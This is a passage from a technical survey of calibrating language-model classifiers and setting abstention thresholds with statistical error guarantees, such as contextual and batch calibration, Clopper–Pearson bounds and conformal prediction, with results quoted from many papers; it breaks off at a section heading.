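When a prompt contains worked examples, a model may be biased toward one label word before it is given the text to classify. *Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) found that swapping two examples lowered a small GPT-3 model's accuracy on film reviews from 88.5% to 51.3%. The models tested were biased toward labels frequent in the prompt, labels near its end, and words common in the training data. This bias usually shifted the scores in a simple way. With one prompt, a threshold of 68% instead of 50% would have given 94% accuracy.

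Finding that threshold takes labelled examples. Zhao and colleagues propose contextual calibration, which estimates a threshold without them. The analyst keeps the prompt but replaces the text to classify with a placeholder such as "N/A" and records the probability of each label. A placeholder has no sentiment, so any preference must come from the prompt or the model. For each real text, the analyst then divides each label's probability by that label's probability for the placeholder, and picks the label with the higher ratio. In one case the model gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being "Positive", so a review would need more than 61.8% to count as positive. Zhao and colleagues average over three placeholders. They use "calibration" in the sense of zeroing a weighing scale, not in the statistical sense.

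Several later methods differ mainly in how they choose the zero point. Guo and Yuan (2026), in *Label Collapse in Diffusion Language Model In-Context Learning*, write them as one rule for two labels:

answer "positive" if s(x) > c

Here s(x) is the log-odds of the two label words for text x, and c is the reference point.

| Method | Reference point c | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0 | Nothing |
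| Contextual calibration | Score of placeholders such as "N/A" | A few extra model calls per prompt |
| Domain-context calibration | Average score of random words from the task's own texts | Unlabelled texts and about 20 extra calls |
| Batch calibration | Average score of the texts to classify | A batch of unlabelled texts |
| Centring on a balanced set | Average score of labelled texts, with equally many from each class | About 100 labelled texts |

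For a given prompt, each of these methods compares every text's score with the same threshold c, so it moves the threshold but cannot change the AUROC.

Labels that consist of several tokens need a further step. A label's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, which favours short labels. Dividing by the placeholder's probability then overcorrects, because a long label's probability for a placeholder is tiny. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2025), in *Mitigating Label Length Bias in Large Language Models*, first take the nth root of the probability of an n-token label, and only then divide by the corresponding value for placeholders. With two labels the score becomes

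s(x) = (1/n₁) log P(label 1) − (1/n₂) log P(label 2)

and the placeholders again supply c. If both labels have one token, this is contextual calibration. If their lengths differ, the score itself changes, and so can the ranking.

### Large gains on some models, losses on others

Contextual calibration worked well on the now very old GPT-3. With eight worked examples, it raised the smallest version's accuracy on film reviews from 54% to 82%. The largest version started at 95.6% and lost 0.3 points. *Batch Calibration* (Zhou, Wan and colleagues, 2023) compared the methods on 13 language tasks, using two sizes of Google's PaLM 2 and one worked example per class.

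| Average accuracy | Uncorrected | Contextual | Domain-context | Batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 2-S | 66.2% | 62.4% | 65.0% | 74.4% |
| PaLM 2-L | 75.2% | 77.8% | 76.9% | 81.1% |

Contextual calibration did worst on tasks that compare two texts. It lowered the smaller model's accuracy from 81% to 57% when the task was to judge whether a sentence answers a question. Zhou and colleagues suggest that a placeholder isn't neutral in such tasks, because "N/A" as both question and answer looks like a match. Batch calibration avoids the problem by using real texts, and about ten unlabelled ones were enough for most of the gain.

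Correcting the scores helps less when a model has little bias towards particular answers. *RBCorr* (Bhatt and Ivanova, 2026) tested centring on a balanced set with 12 open models of up to 70 billion parameters, and found that larger and instruction-tuned models usually spread their answers more evenly before correction. The table shows some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with changes in percentage points.

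| Task and model version | Uncorrected accuracy | Contextual | Batch | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension, 2 options, base | 59.0% | +11.8 | +26.5 | +28.9 |
| Reading comprehension, 2 options, instruction-tuned | 86.6% | +2.8 | +2.1 | +2.1 |
| Entailment (SNLI), 3 options, base | 49.0% | +11.7 | +4.3 | +5.4 |
| Entailment (SNLI), 3 options, instruction-tuned | 53.4% | +1.2 | +2.2 | +3.7 |
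| Science questions, 4 options, base | 52.1% | −10.5 | +0.3 | +0.2 |
| Science questions, 4 options, instruction-tuned | 56.5% | −1.7 | −0.2 | −0.4 |

Length-normalised calibration helped most where there were many long labels. For banking queries with 77 possible labels, it raised the macro-F1 of Llama 3.1 8B from 38 to 60 points. Averaged over eight datasets, it beat the next-best method by 6.9 to 8.8 points, depending on the model. But for news topics with four short labels, it lowered the same model's score from 84 to 78. With contextual calibration that lacked the length correction, scores fell to nearly zero on several datasets.

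Guo and Yuan tested the corrections on the most obvious failures, where a model gives at least 80% of the texts the same label. They used five models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. Llama-3 and Qwen3.5 write from left to right, and the other three are diffusion models, which fill in masked words over several steps. With eight worked examples, the models failed this way in 45 of 86 combinations of model and label pair. Contextual and domain-context calibration each restored a reasonable balance between the labels in 16 of the 45. Length-normalised scoring did so in none of the 15 where Guo and Yuan tried it.

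Batch calibration restored the balance between the two labels in all 45 cases. This is weak evidence that it repaired the classifications, because subtracting the average from a list of random numbers also leaves about half of them on each side of zero. Accuracy is more informative, and it recovered in 36 cases. In the other nine, the centred scores contained no information about the text. Many of the label pairs were arbitrary, such as "circle" and "square", so the failure rate is a poor guide to how often calibration would fail with ordinary labels.

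Placeholders failed in most of these cases because they captured only part of the bias. Suppose a model's average log-odds on real texts is 8 and a placeholder scores 4. Subtracting 4 leaves an average of 4, so nearly every text still gets the same label. Among the 38 most extreme cases, contextual calibration never worked when the placeholder's score was less than 55% of the average score on real texts. It worked in four of the five cases where the placeholder's score was at least 80% of that average. Villuri and colleagues had the same difficulty with their small logic model, whose accuracy rose only to 55.9% with placeholders. The estimated offset varied by two standard deviations depending on the placeholder.

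Contextual calibration, which divides a model's scores by its output for a placeholder input, also failed on some of the newest classifiers. *Typed Decision Models under Prevalence Shift and Label Budgets* (Iqbal, Nasim and Saleem, 2026) tested two ordinary language models and three systems, including Jev, that return probabilities instead of text. On financial sentiment and hate speech, the correction lowered the macro-F1 of all five by 7.6 to 27 points. Jev often returns probabilities of exactly zero, so dividing by its placeholder output can produce enormous corrections.

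### Centring on the median assumes balanced classes

The median margin was a good threshold for the small logic model because exactly half of the conclusions were valid. With a threshold at the median, a model answers "yes" to half of the items, however many are actually positive. If only 10% are positive, at least 40% of all items become false positives, even if the model ranks every positive above every negative.

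Batch calibration has nearly the same problem because it centres the scores on their average. The next table shows the results of applying five thresholds to 1,000 items, 100 of them positive, in the earlier example of two bell curves with means 0 and 2.

| Threshold | Value | Positives found | False positives | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median of all scores | 0.13 | 97 | 403 | 59% |
| Average of all scores | 0.20 | 96 | 379 | 62% |
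| Midpoint between the class means | 1.00 | 84 | 143 | 84% |
| 90th percentile of all scores | 1.72 | 61 | 39 | 92% |
| Midpoint, corrected for the base rate | 2.10 | 46 | 16 | 93% |

The tests above could hardly reveal this problem, because Bhatt and Ivanova balanced their test sets, as did Guo and Yuan. Zhou and colleagues included some unbalanced tasks. On one, a paraphrase test in which about two thirds of the pairs are paraphrases, batch calibration lowered the larger model's accuracy from 73.2% to 70.4%. They also offer a version that subtracts a fraction or a multiple of the average, and the analyst uses labelled examples to choose how much. On the paraphrase test, this version raised the smaller model's accuracy to 74.3%, from 68.6% with ordinary batch calibration, but its average gain over all 13 tasks was only one percentage point.

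If the base rate is known, there are two easy repairs. One is to replace the median with the matching percentile, so that the model answers "yes" to the top 10%. This needs no labels, and false positives and misses then come out equal in number. The other starts from calibrated log-odds for an old base rate π and converts them to a new one, π′:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[π′/(1 − π′)] − ln[π/(1 − π)]

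When the share of positives falls from 50% to 10%, the correction adds ln(1/9), or about −2.2, to each item's log-odds. An item that had a 50% chance of being positive now has a 10% chance, and one that had a 90% chance now has a 50% chance. In the example, this correction gives the threshold in the last row of the table, at which the classifier misses 54 of the 100 positives.

Iqbal and colleagues describe a bank where complaints rise from one message in ten to four in ten after an outage. The formula adds ln 6, about 1.8, to the log-odds of "complaint", so a message scored at 50% rises to 86%. *Online Bayesian Imbalanced Learning with Bregman-Calibrated Deep Networks*, a paper on changing base rates, notes that Platt scaling and isotonic regression do not make this adjustment. A calibration curve fitted before the outage still reflects the old frequencies.

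The formula requires the mix of texts within each class to stay the same while the class frequencies change. If the outage also produces a new kind of complaint, the formula may no longer apply. The log-odds must also be on the right scale. If the model in the example doubled all its log-odds, adding −2.2 would move the threshold only to 1.55, and accuracy would be 91% instead of 93%. Platt scaling on labelled data from the old base rate corrects the scale before the formula is applied.

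### When nobody knows the base rate

If a model answers "yes" to 70% of unlabelled items, it may be biased, or 70% of the items may be positive. The average score cannot distinguish between these explanations. *Learning What the True Labels Would Teach* (2026) describes the same problem in CLIP, a model that matches images to class names. CLIP gives too little probability to some names, such as an aircraft variant named without its manufacturer. A correction should remove this bias but preserve real differences in how many images belong to each class. The paper's method prepares one set of class frequencies for each explanation and uses the images to choose between them.

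For text classifiers, Iqbal and colleagues tested a procedure that estimates how the base rate has changed since an earlier period. It uses the model's average prediction on earlier unlabelled texts as the starting class frequencies. It then multiplies each class's probability in the new predictions by the ratio of that class's estimated new frequency to its starting frequency, rescales the probabilities for each text to sum to one, and averages them across texts to get the next estimate. It repeats these steps until the estimate stops changing.

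In simulated shifts, the procedure lowered Jev's calibration error by 2.7 percentage points on financial sentiment and 1.8 on hate speech, with no clear effect on three other datasets. Correction with labels reduced the error much more. On hate speech, the procedure alone reduced it from 0.271 to 0.254. Fitting a temperature and a separate offset for each class on labelled examples before applying the procedure reduced it to 0.071. These figures measure the quality of the probabilities, not how many classifications improved.

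Starting the procedure from the true class frequencies raised Jev's error on financial sentiment from 0.107 to 0.172, while starting from Jev's own average probabilities lowered it to 0.089. Jev gives "neutral" an average probability of 41%, although 59.5% of the sentences are neutral. A procedure that starts from 59.5% treats this gap as a fall in the number of neutral sentences and lowers the probability of "neutral" further. Starting from Jev's own average avoids that mistake but doesn't correct its bias against "neutral".

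### Changing the score itself

Some corrections can improve the ranking because they use information that the margin leaves out. *The Silent Vote* (Badhe, Tiwari and Shah, 2026) adds the probabilities of words that resemble each label. Suppose a model gives "joy" 2% and "sadness" 1% for each of two texts, but for the second text it also gives "grief" 30%. The usual calculation ignores "grief" and gives 67% joy for both. Badhe and colleagues take the 50 most likely tokens, use the model's internal representations to measure how similar each one is to the label words, and add the probabilities of the close matches, giving more weight to the more similar ones. The score for the second text then favours sadness.

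On a set of online comments rated for toxicity, this raised the AUROC of Qwen-3-1.7B from 0.784 to 0.882 and that of Phi-4-mini from 0.812 to 0.835. Calibration error fell by more than three quarters in both models. Neither has more than 4 billion parameters, so it is unclear how much evidence larger models place on words outside the label set.

### How many labels a correction needs

A bias-only correction needs the fewest labels because it estimates a single number. If each class's scores have a standard deviation of 1 and n items are split equally between the classes, the estimated midpoint between the class means has a standard error of 1/√n. With 100 items the standard error is 0.1, and an error of this size lowers accuracy in the balanced two-bell-curve example by about 0.1 percentage points. With 20 items it is 0.22, which lowers accuracy by about 0.6 points. Bhatt and Ivanova likewise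 found that accuracy improved little beyond 100 items.

When positives are rare, building a balanced set takes a lot of labelling. At a base rate of 10%, finding 50 positives means labelling about 500 items. It takes less work to label 100 random items, about ten of which will be positive, and average the scores of each class separately. The midpoint between the two averages then has a standard error of about 0.17, and the threshold is that midpoint plus the adjustment from the base-rate formula.

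Platt scaling also has to estimate a slope, and isotonic regression has to estimate the height of every step. A height estimated from 100 items has a standard error of up to 5 percentage points, and a curve with ten such steps needs about 1,000 labelled items. Iqbal and colleagues fitted their temperatures and class offsets on 498 to 2,994 labelled items per dataset.

Offsets fitted to labels from one setting rarely work in another. Bhatt and Ivanova applied offsets from one model, prompt format or dataset to another, and counted a transfer as successful if it kept at least 80% of both the accuracy gain and the reduction in bias. Only 10% of transfers between models succeeded, 10% between prompt formats and 22% between datasets.

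Anyone who has labels can also use them to train a model, which can improve the ranking as well as the threshold. Iqbal and colleagues used 100 labelled examples to train a small set of added weights for Qwen3.5-4B, and the resulting model beat Jev by 8.5 points of macro-F1 on financial sentiment and 7.0 on hate speech. When the task was to sort requests into 150 kinds, Jev already scored 98 points, and the trained model only roughly matched it even with 2,500 labels.

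Applying an increasing function to a two-class score cannot raise accuracy above that of the best threshold on the original score. On the longer maze walks, where the small model's margin had an AUROC of 0.538, the best threshold would be about 53% accurate if the scores for the two classes follow normal distributions with equal spread. Correcting the output scores also cannot recover evidence that only a probe on the activations can find, or settle a disagreement between annotators.

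A reversed ranking, in which high scores mean "no", is a partial exception. Isotonic regression would flatten the scores to a nearly constant value, but Platt scaling can repair the ranking if the analyst allows the slope a to be negative when fitting it to the labelled examples. A single slope would not work for the model that Laubrock trained on news, because its ranking was reversed only for chat messages.

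## Can an abstention threshold keep errors below a target?

Even when no correction can improve how the scores rank answers, a model can still abstain where its confidence is low. Suppose a user wants at most 5% of the answers given to be wrong. If the confidence threshold is set where 5% of the answers given on a calibration set were wrong, the selective risk (the true error rate among answers given) may still be above 5%, because the calibration set is only a sample. Risk-control methods add a safety margin so that users can know how likely the selective risk is to meet the target.

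### From a calibration set to a threshold

Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, describe a simple version with four steps:

1. Let the model answer every calibration question, and record its confidence and whether it was right.
2. For each candidate threshold, count the answers that pass it and the errors among them.
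3. Calculate an upper bound on the true error rate at that threshold.
4. Among the thresholds whose bound does not exceed the target, choose the one with the greatest coverage. If there are none, report that the target is "unattainable".

The third step provides the safety margin. Suppose a threshold fixed in advance accepts 59 calibration answers and all of them are right. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of 59 right answers in a row would be 0.95^59, or 4.8%. A higher error rate would make it even less likely. The result therefore supports an error rate under 5% with 95% confidence. With 58 answers the chance would be 5.1%, which is too high for 95% confidence. If one accepted answer is wrong, the same claim requires 93 accepted answers, and if two are wrong it requires 124.

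This is the Clopper–Pearson bound. For k errors among n accepted answers, it is the error rate u that solves

P(at most k errors among n answers, if the error rate is u) = δ

where δ is the accepted chance that the claim is false, here 5%. Dong and Shinnou also test the Hoeffding bound, k/n + √(ln(1/δ)/2n), which is easier to calculate but looser. It needs 600 answers without an error to support the same 5% claim.

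In the following invented example, the target is 10% and three thresholds fixed in advance accept different numbers of calibration answers.

| Threshold | Accepted | Wrong | Observed error rate | Clopper–Pearson bound | Hoeffding bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 100 | 4 | 4% | 8.9% | 16.2% |
| Medium | 200 | 12 | 6% | 9.5% | 14.7% |
| Loose | 300 | 24 | 8% | 11.1% | 15.1% |

All three observed error rates are below 10%, but only the strict and medium thresholds pass with the Clopper–Pearson bound, and none passes with Hoeffding's. Dong and Shinnou found a similar difference when they tested Qwen2.5-14B, which got 8.8% of the questions wrong on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. With a target of 5% and thresholds chosen using Clopper–Pearson, the model could answer 62% of the test questions at an average error rate of 4.0%. With Hoeffding's bound, no threshold passed in any of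 100 random splits of the data.

### Why trying many thresholds weakens the claim

The 95% confidence applies to one threshold chosen before looking at the data. Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that one passes by luck. If 20 thresholds were all slightly too loose and each had an independent 5% chance of passing, at least one would pass 64% of the time. In practice, the thresholds share most of their accepted answers, so the chance is lower than 64%, but it can still exceed 5%.

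In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) scanned 100 thresholds, using 95% confidence for each without correcting for multiple testing. On science questions, the test error rate exceeded the 10% target in 9% to 11% of random splits, above the nominal limit of 5%. They attribute this to the small calibration set. However, the Clopper–Pearson bound is valid for a fixed threshold at any sample size, so the missing correction and chance variation in the test half are more likely causes.

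One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides δ by the number of thresholds. With 100 thresholds, a 5% target then requires 149 accepted answers without an error instead of 59. In the example above, correcting for three thresholds raises the bounds for the strict and medium thresholds to 10.5% and 10.6%, so neither passes.

Fixed-sequence testing is usually less conservative. The analyst tests the thresholds from strictest to loosest, each at the full 95% confidence, and stops at the first failure. The analyst can end up with a threshold whose true error rate is too high only if the first such threshold tested passes, and the chance of that is at most 5%. In the example, the strict and medium thresholds pass and the loose one fails, so the analyst uses the medium one.

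The scan can also stop too early, because the strictest thresholds accept the fewest answers and so have the loosest bounds. *SHIFT-JEV* (Saeed, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) used fixed-sequence testing for models that choose from a list of options. In one of six runs with a 5% target, the strictest threshold failed and ended the scan, although later ones would have passed.

Published methods do not always apply these corrections consistently. Dong and Shinnou's proof divides δ by the number of thresholds, but their algorithm uses the undivided δ. They cite fixed-sequence testing, but the algorithm continues after a failure and keeps the loosest threshold that passes. Neither the proof nor fixed-sequence testing covers that procedure. *COIN* (2025) argues that no correction is necessary because the error rate typically rises as the threshold becomes looser. This reasoning works only if the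 scan stops at the first failure, since otherwise a looser threshold could pass by luck. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) avoids the problem by accepting a threshold only if every stricter one also passes.

*Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (Wang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an exact counterexample to another published rule that scans every threshold. That rule is supposed to meet the target on average over calibration sets, which is a weaker guarantee than meeting it with 95% confidence. In the counterexample, with 25 calibration items and a target of 20%, the rule's error rate is 20.8%.

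The alternative method uses separate data to certify a strict starting threshold, then loosens it by a limited amount. This guarantee can greatly reduce the share of questions the model answers. On TriviaQA with a 20% target error rate, Qwen2.5-7B answered 0.4% of the questions under the new method, compared with 35% under the old rule, which had an observed error rate of 19.9%. The old rule's error rate stayed below 20.3% on all 12 combinations of model and dataset, so its flaw had little effect on these data.

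Even a correct guarantee is limited, because finding no threshold counts as a success. For Vicuna-13B on a commonsense test, Dong and Shinnou found a threshold for the 5% target in only 14 of 100 splits. In those 14 splits, the test error rate averaged 5.5%, above the target. When a threshold passes only occasionally, the calibration sets on which it passes tend to be those with a low error rate by chance.

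### What conformal prediction guarantees instead

Conformal prediction also turns a calibration set into a guarantee, but about sets of answers. For multiple-choice questions, the analyst notes the probability that the model gave to the right option of each calibration question, and finds a cutoff that about 90% of these probabilities reach. For a new question, the method returns every option whose probability reaches the cutoff. On average, 90% of such sets contain the right option. (The literature calls this share "coverage" too, although it has nothing to do with how many questions receive an answer.)

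Mariya (2026), in *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English*, tested conformal prediction, which selects a set of answer options for each question, on 2,816 English and 4,927 Arabic exam questions. The share of sets that contained the right option was within 0.6 percentage points of the target in all 24 settings. But Qwen2.5-7B's English sets contained 2.5 of the four options on average, and a quarter of them contained all four.

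If a model answers only when the set has a single option, the 90% guarantee doesn't carry over to the questions it answers, because the guarantee averages over all sets, including the full ones that cannot be wrong. Qwen's single-option sets were right 87% of the time in English and 78% in Arabic. Saeed and colleagues also tried the single-option rule on altered test data with a target error rate of 10%. The average selective risk was 24.5% for a model with 0.6 billion parameters and 12.1% for one with 4 billion.

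*Mitigating LLM Hallucinations via Conformal Abstention* (Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues, 2024) defines a method that limits yet another quantity, the number of wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the model declines. Suppose a model answers 20 of 100 questions and gets 8 wrong. Its error rate by this definition is 8%, but its selective risk is 40%, which is the error rate experienced by a user who sees only the answers.

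This quantity is easier to control because a stricter threshold can never increase it. The basic method chooses the loosest threshold that satisfies

(wrong answers + 1) / (calibration questions + 1) ≤ target

With 99 calibration questions and a 10% target, the method allows nine wrong answers. The guarantee holds on average over calibration sets, so the error rate at an individual threshold may exceed the target. Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues also give versions that hold with high probability, but these still count errors as a share of all questions, including those the model declines to answer.

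### When the questions change

All these guarantees assume that calibration questions and future questions behave like random draws from the same source. A change in the mix of questions breaks this assumption. Suppose that at a given threshold a model's answers are wrong 4% of the time on easy questions and 20% on hard ones. If three quarters of the accepted answers are to easy questions, selective risk is 8%. If that share falls to half, selective risk rises to 12%, although the model and its threshold have not changed.

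Salem and colleagues found that when the mix shifted in this way, a single threshold let errors exceed the target in up to 47% of trials. They propose separate thresholds for easy, medium and hard questions. Even without a shift, using separate thresholds reduced the share of science questions that Qwen3-4B answered from 85% to 48%.

Saeed and colleagues made larger changes, including new subjects, longer lists of options and requests that fit none of the options. They ran 27 tests per model with a 10% target and 90% confidence, so up to about three violations would be unsurprising even without any change. When the threshold applied to the probability of the top option, Qwen3-0.6B exceeded the target in 15 tests and Qwen3-4B in 5. A learned score, which also used the number of options and the gap between the top two options, reduced these counts to 5 and 3. A top probability of 60% probably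 means something different with two options than with 77, which would explain why the first threshold transferred badly. The tests share many questions, so the counts are only rough guides.

A move to a different dataset can do more damage. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, studied 16 such moves, in which the model's overall error rate on the new data was above the target. A fixed threshold missed the target in 14 of them, as did a method that adjusts the threshold after each answer, at every speed of adjustment tested. When the data changed gradually, the adjusting method cut the violation rate from 60% to 4%. However, it requires checking whether each answer was right, which many applications cannot do.

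### Discrimination sets the price

A guarantee controls the error rate, but the number of questions the model can still answer depends on how its answers are ranked by confidence. Mariya measured this for Qwen and for Jais, a model adapted to Arabic, by keeping only their most confident answers.

| | Qwen, English | Qwen, Arabic | Jais, English | Jais, Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC of confidence | 0.734 | 0.646 | 0.600 | 0.579 |
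| ECE after temperature scaling | 0.068 | 0.035 | 0.042 | 0.042 |
| Error rate, all questions | 0.439 | 0.570 | 0.631 | 0.692 |
| Error rate, most confident 60% | 0.308 | 0.493 | 0.590 | 0.658 |
| Error rate, most confident 20% | 0.098 | 0.354 | 0.448 | 0.543 |

When Qwen answered only the fifth of questions it was most confident about, its error rate fell by 78% in English but only 38% in Arabic. Calibration doesn't explain the difference, since Qwen's expected calibration error after scaling was lower in Arabic. The study also can't show that language caused it, because the English and Arabic questions come from different exams and differ in subject, level and number of options.

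Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, give a clearer example of calibration and ranking leading to opposite conclusions. They trained three sizes of a model that gives a probability for each option in a list, and tested them on about 300,000 decisions in general knowledge, medicine, law and finance.

| | 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0.27% | 0.64% | 1.00% |
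| Error rate at 100% coverage | 16.9% | 15.9% | 14.0% |
| Error rate at 80% coverage | 7.5% | 6.8% | 5.3% |
| Error rate at 50% coverage | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.4% |

The largest model has the highest ECE but is the best at deferring, partly because it makes fewer errors to begin with. To control for accuracy, Yan and Guo compared each model's risk–coverage curve with the curve of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. The gap was still smallest for the largest model (1.48%, against 1.89% for the smallest model).

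The smallest model's overall ECE also understates its miscalibration. The model is overconfident on general questions and underconfident on medical and financial ones, and these errors partly cancel when all the decisions share the same bins. Within individual subjects, its ECE is between 1.1% and 4.1%. All these calibration errors are small, so the study doesn't show that a badly miscalibrated model would be as easy to use without labelled examples for choosing its threshold.

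### When no useful threshold exists

If a model's overall error rate μ is above the target α, some abstention is unavoidable. Even a perfect ranking, which would withhold only wrong answers, requires a model to abstain on at least

(μ − α) / (1 − α)

of the questions, as Kotte points out. For Qwen's English medical answers and a 10% target, this is (0.439 − 0.10)/0.90, or 38%. A perfect ranking could thus answer 62% of the questions. Qwen's actual ranking reached an error rate of about 10% only at 20% coverage, so imperfect discrimination cost it another 42 percentage points.

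Certifying that errors stay below the target would require declining still more questions. The most confident 20% of answers include 55 errors in about 563, an error rate of 9.8%. If these were calibration data, the Clopper–Pearson upper bound on the error rate would be about 12%, so the threshold would fail. In Arabic, the error rate at the same coverage was 35%, and a threshold that met the target, if there is one, would leave very few answers.

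In the worst case, even a model's most confident answers are unreliable. Saeed and colleagues examined the most confident 5% of Qwen3-0.6B's decisions on bank customers' requests and on financial tweets, and found that between 30% and 60% were wrong. In these cases, more calibration data cannot produce a useful threshold for a 10% error target. Meeting the target requires giving the model better evidence or using a score that ranks its answers better.

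A shortage of labels can also make the method abstain on everything. With a 5% target, the full method of Saeed and colleagues answered none of the altered questions for Qwen3-0.6B and 1.4% for Qwen3-4B, so its lack of violations is weak evidence that it works well. In most runs, the calibration set was too small to certify such a low error rate. The number of labels required rises steeply as the true error rate approaches the target. Certifying a 5% target with 95% confidence takes about 150 accepted answers if 2% of them are wrong, but about 1,300 if 4% are wrong. At 20% coverage, getting 1,300 accepted answers requires labelling about 6,500 questions.

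A user may also need the model to answer a minimum share of the questions. Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, note that a guarantee on errors alone can be "vacuously safe", because a system can satisfy it by declining nearly everything. Their method either certifies a threshold that meets both a maximum selective risk and a minimum coverage on new questions, or certifies none. It uses labelled examples from the old source to check the errors and unlabelled questions from the new source to check the coverage. It assumes that only the mix of inputs has changed, so that a given input is as likely to get a right answer as before. When they moved a question-answering system from Wikipedia passages to news articles, the method certified no threshold. They later estimated that no threshold could have met both requirements.

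## Can prompts, steering or training move the model's own threshold?

Risk-control methods filter a model's answers from outside, whereas prompts, steering and training are meant to make the model itself decline when it should. Each of these three can shift the threshold, improve discrimination or do both. If the error rate among the model's answers falls, we can't tell from that alone which happened.

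### Points for abstaining

In *I-CALM*, Zong, Li and colleagues (2026) tell a model that a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0.4. If the answer is right with probability p, answering earns p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 points on average, which is more than "I don't know" earns when p is above 70%. The prompt also asks the model to state its confidence and lists five principles, one of which is to make no assumptions without evidence. The points appear only in the prompt and are not used to train the model.

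The researchers first let the model answer or abstain, then ask for its best guess on each question where it abstained. This gives them an answer to every question that they can mark right or wrong. They add the share of wrong answers that the model withheld to the share of right answers that it gave, then subtract 1. The resulting score, J, is 0 for random abstention and 1 for perfect abstention.

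The table shows results on PopQA, a question set that includes many obscure facts. The researchers set the cutoff on stated confidence so that its coverage matched I-CALM's.

| | GPT-5 mini: coverage | GPT-5 mini: risk | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: coverage | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite: risk | Llama 3 8B: coverage | Llama 3 8B: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 97% | 53.3% | 99.9% | 44.4% | 96.3% | 68.3% |
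| Permission to say "I don't know" | 29.0% | 22.0% | 70.4% | 32.5% | 0.2% | 12.1% |
| Cutoff on stated confidence | 56.4% | 32.3% | 70.6% | 33.0% | 44.7% | 57.1% |
| I-CALM | 56.4% | 35.5% | 70.6% | 32.2% | 44.7% | 51.5% |

A prompt that lets the model say "I don't know" when uncertain does not specify how uncertain it must be, and with this prompt Llama answered only two questions in a thousand. I-CALM avoided this extreme, but a plain cutoff on stated confidence worked better for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report that I-CALM improves J by an average of 28.7% over the strongest alternative with the same coverage. That average combines an 8% loss for GPT-5 mini with gains of 16% for Gemini and 78% for Llama, so it mostly reflects Llama, the oldest and weakest of the three models.

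J also depends on where the threshold is, so a higher J does not prove that the model has become better at spotting its errors. If withholding a wrong answer counts as a hit and withholding a right one as a false alarm, GPT-5 mini's d′ is about 1.2 with or without the five principles, but the principles raise J from 0.38 to 0.44 by moving an overly permissive threshold closer to neutral. The I-CALM prompt did improve Llama's choice of which questions to skip, since at the same coverage its d′ was 1.3 with I-CALM and 0.7 with the confidence cutoff.

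### Why a reward worked where penalties did not

Wang and colleagues found that penalties of up to 100 points left abstention almost flat, and GPT-5-mini was among their models. The I-CALM experiments include a similar test. In the next table, the required confidence follows from the payoffs, and the coverage and d′ follow from the published shares of right and wrong answers. (The paper prints a coverage of 56% for the first row, which doesn't fit its other figures for that row.)

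| Right answer | Wrong answer | Abstaining | Confidence required | Coverage of GPT-5 mini | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | −1 | +0.4 | 70% | 69% | 1.2 |
| +100 | −1 | +0.4 | 1.4% | 75% | 1.3 |
| +1 | −100 | +0.4 | 99.4% | 69% | 1.3 |
| +1 | −1 | +40 | Never worth answering | 43% | 1.2 |

Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 had no effect on coverage, which agrees with the earlier study. Raising the reward for abstaining cut coverage by more than a third while d′ stayed steady, which indicates that the reward moved only the threshold. GPT-5 mini still answered 43% of the questions when abstaining earned 40 points and no answer could earn more than 1, so it evidently doesn't calculate the expected score.

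One explanation is that a reward for abstaining makes it look like a good outcome, while a payoff of zero makes it look like a failure. To test this, researchers could subtract 0.4 from every payoff, so that a right answer scores 0.6, a wrong one scores −1.4 and abstaining scores 0. This would remove the reward for abstaining without changing the incentives. If coverage rose, the model would be reacting to the wording rather than to the stakes.

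For Gemini and Llama, the largest improvement came from adding the five principles, not the payoffs. GPT-5 mini's coverage fell to 25% when the prompt did not ask for a confidence rating. The full prompt had a higher J than the versions without the principles in 14 of 15 combinations of five models and three datasets, which include these three models' results on PopQA. The full prompt therefore works fairly widely, although the effect of each part varies by model.

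### Whose answer the model is judging

Prompts that rely on a model's stated confidence inherit its biases, and one of these depends on who appears to have given the answer. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, gave six open models a multiple-choice question with an answer and asked how likely the answer was to be correct. The answer appeared in the model's own turn in one version and in the user's message in the other.

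The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared to be their own. The average difference was 16 percentage points for the probability of "true", 18 for a stated percentage and 27 for a choice among phrases from "very low" to "very high". It ranged from 2.5 points for Llama 3.1 70B to 46 for Qwen3 30B on the phrases. GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8 to 22 points. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues therefore recommend presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking for a rating.

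This advice is easy to apply, but it may only lower the models' confidence across the board. The researchers tried all four options of each question, so three quarters of the answers were wrong, and any general drop in confidence reduces the calibration error on such a set. They report calibration errors and average confidence, not AUROC, so it is unclear whether the models also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models also remained overconfident. The four options exclude one another, so their confidence values should sum to 100%, but they still summed to between 135% and 243% when the user seemed to have given the answer.

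Because of this bias, an abstention cutoff fitted to answers presented as the model's own is wrong for answers presented as the user's, and vice versa. If a model rated an answer at 80% when it was presented as its own and at 62% when it was presented as the user's, the answer would pass a 70% threshold only in the first case. Kumaran and colleagues measured verbal confidence with a prompt that described each answer as one the model had given before, which may have raised those ratings too.

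### Measuring reluctance against a fixed scale

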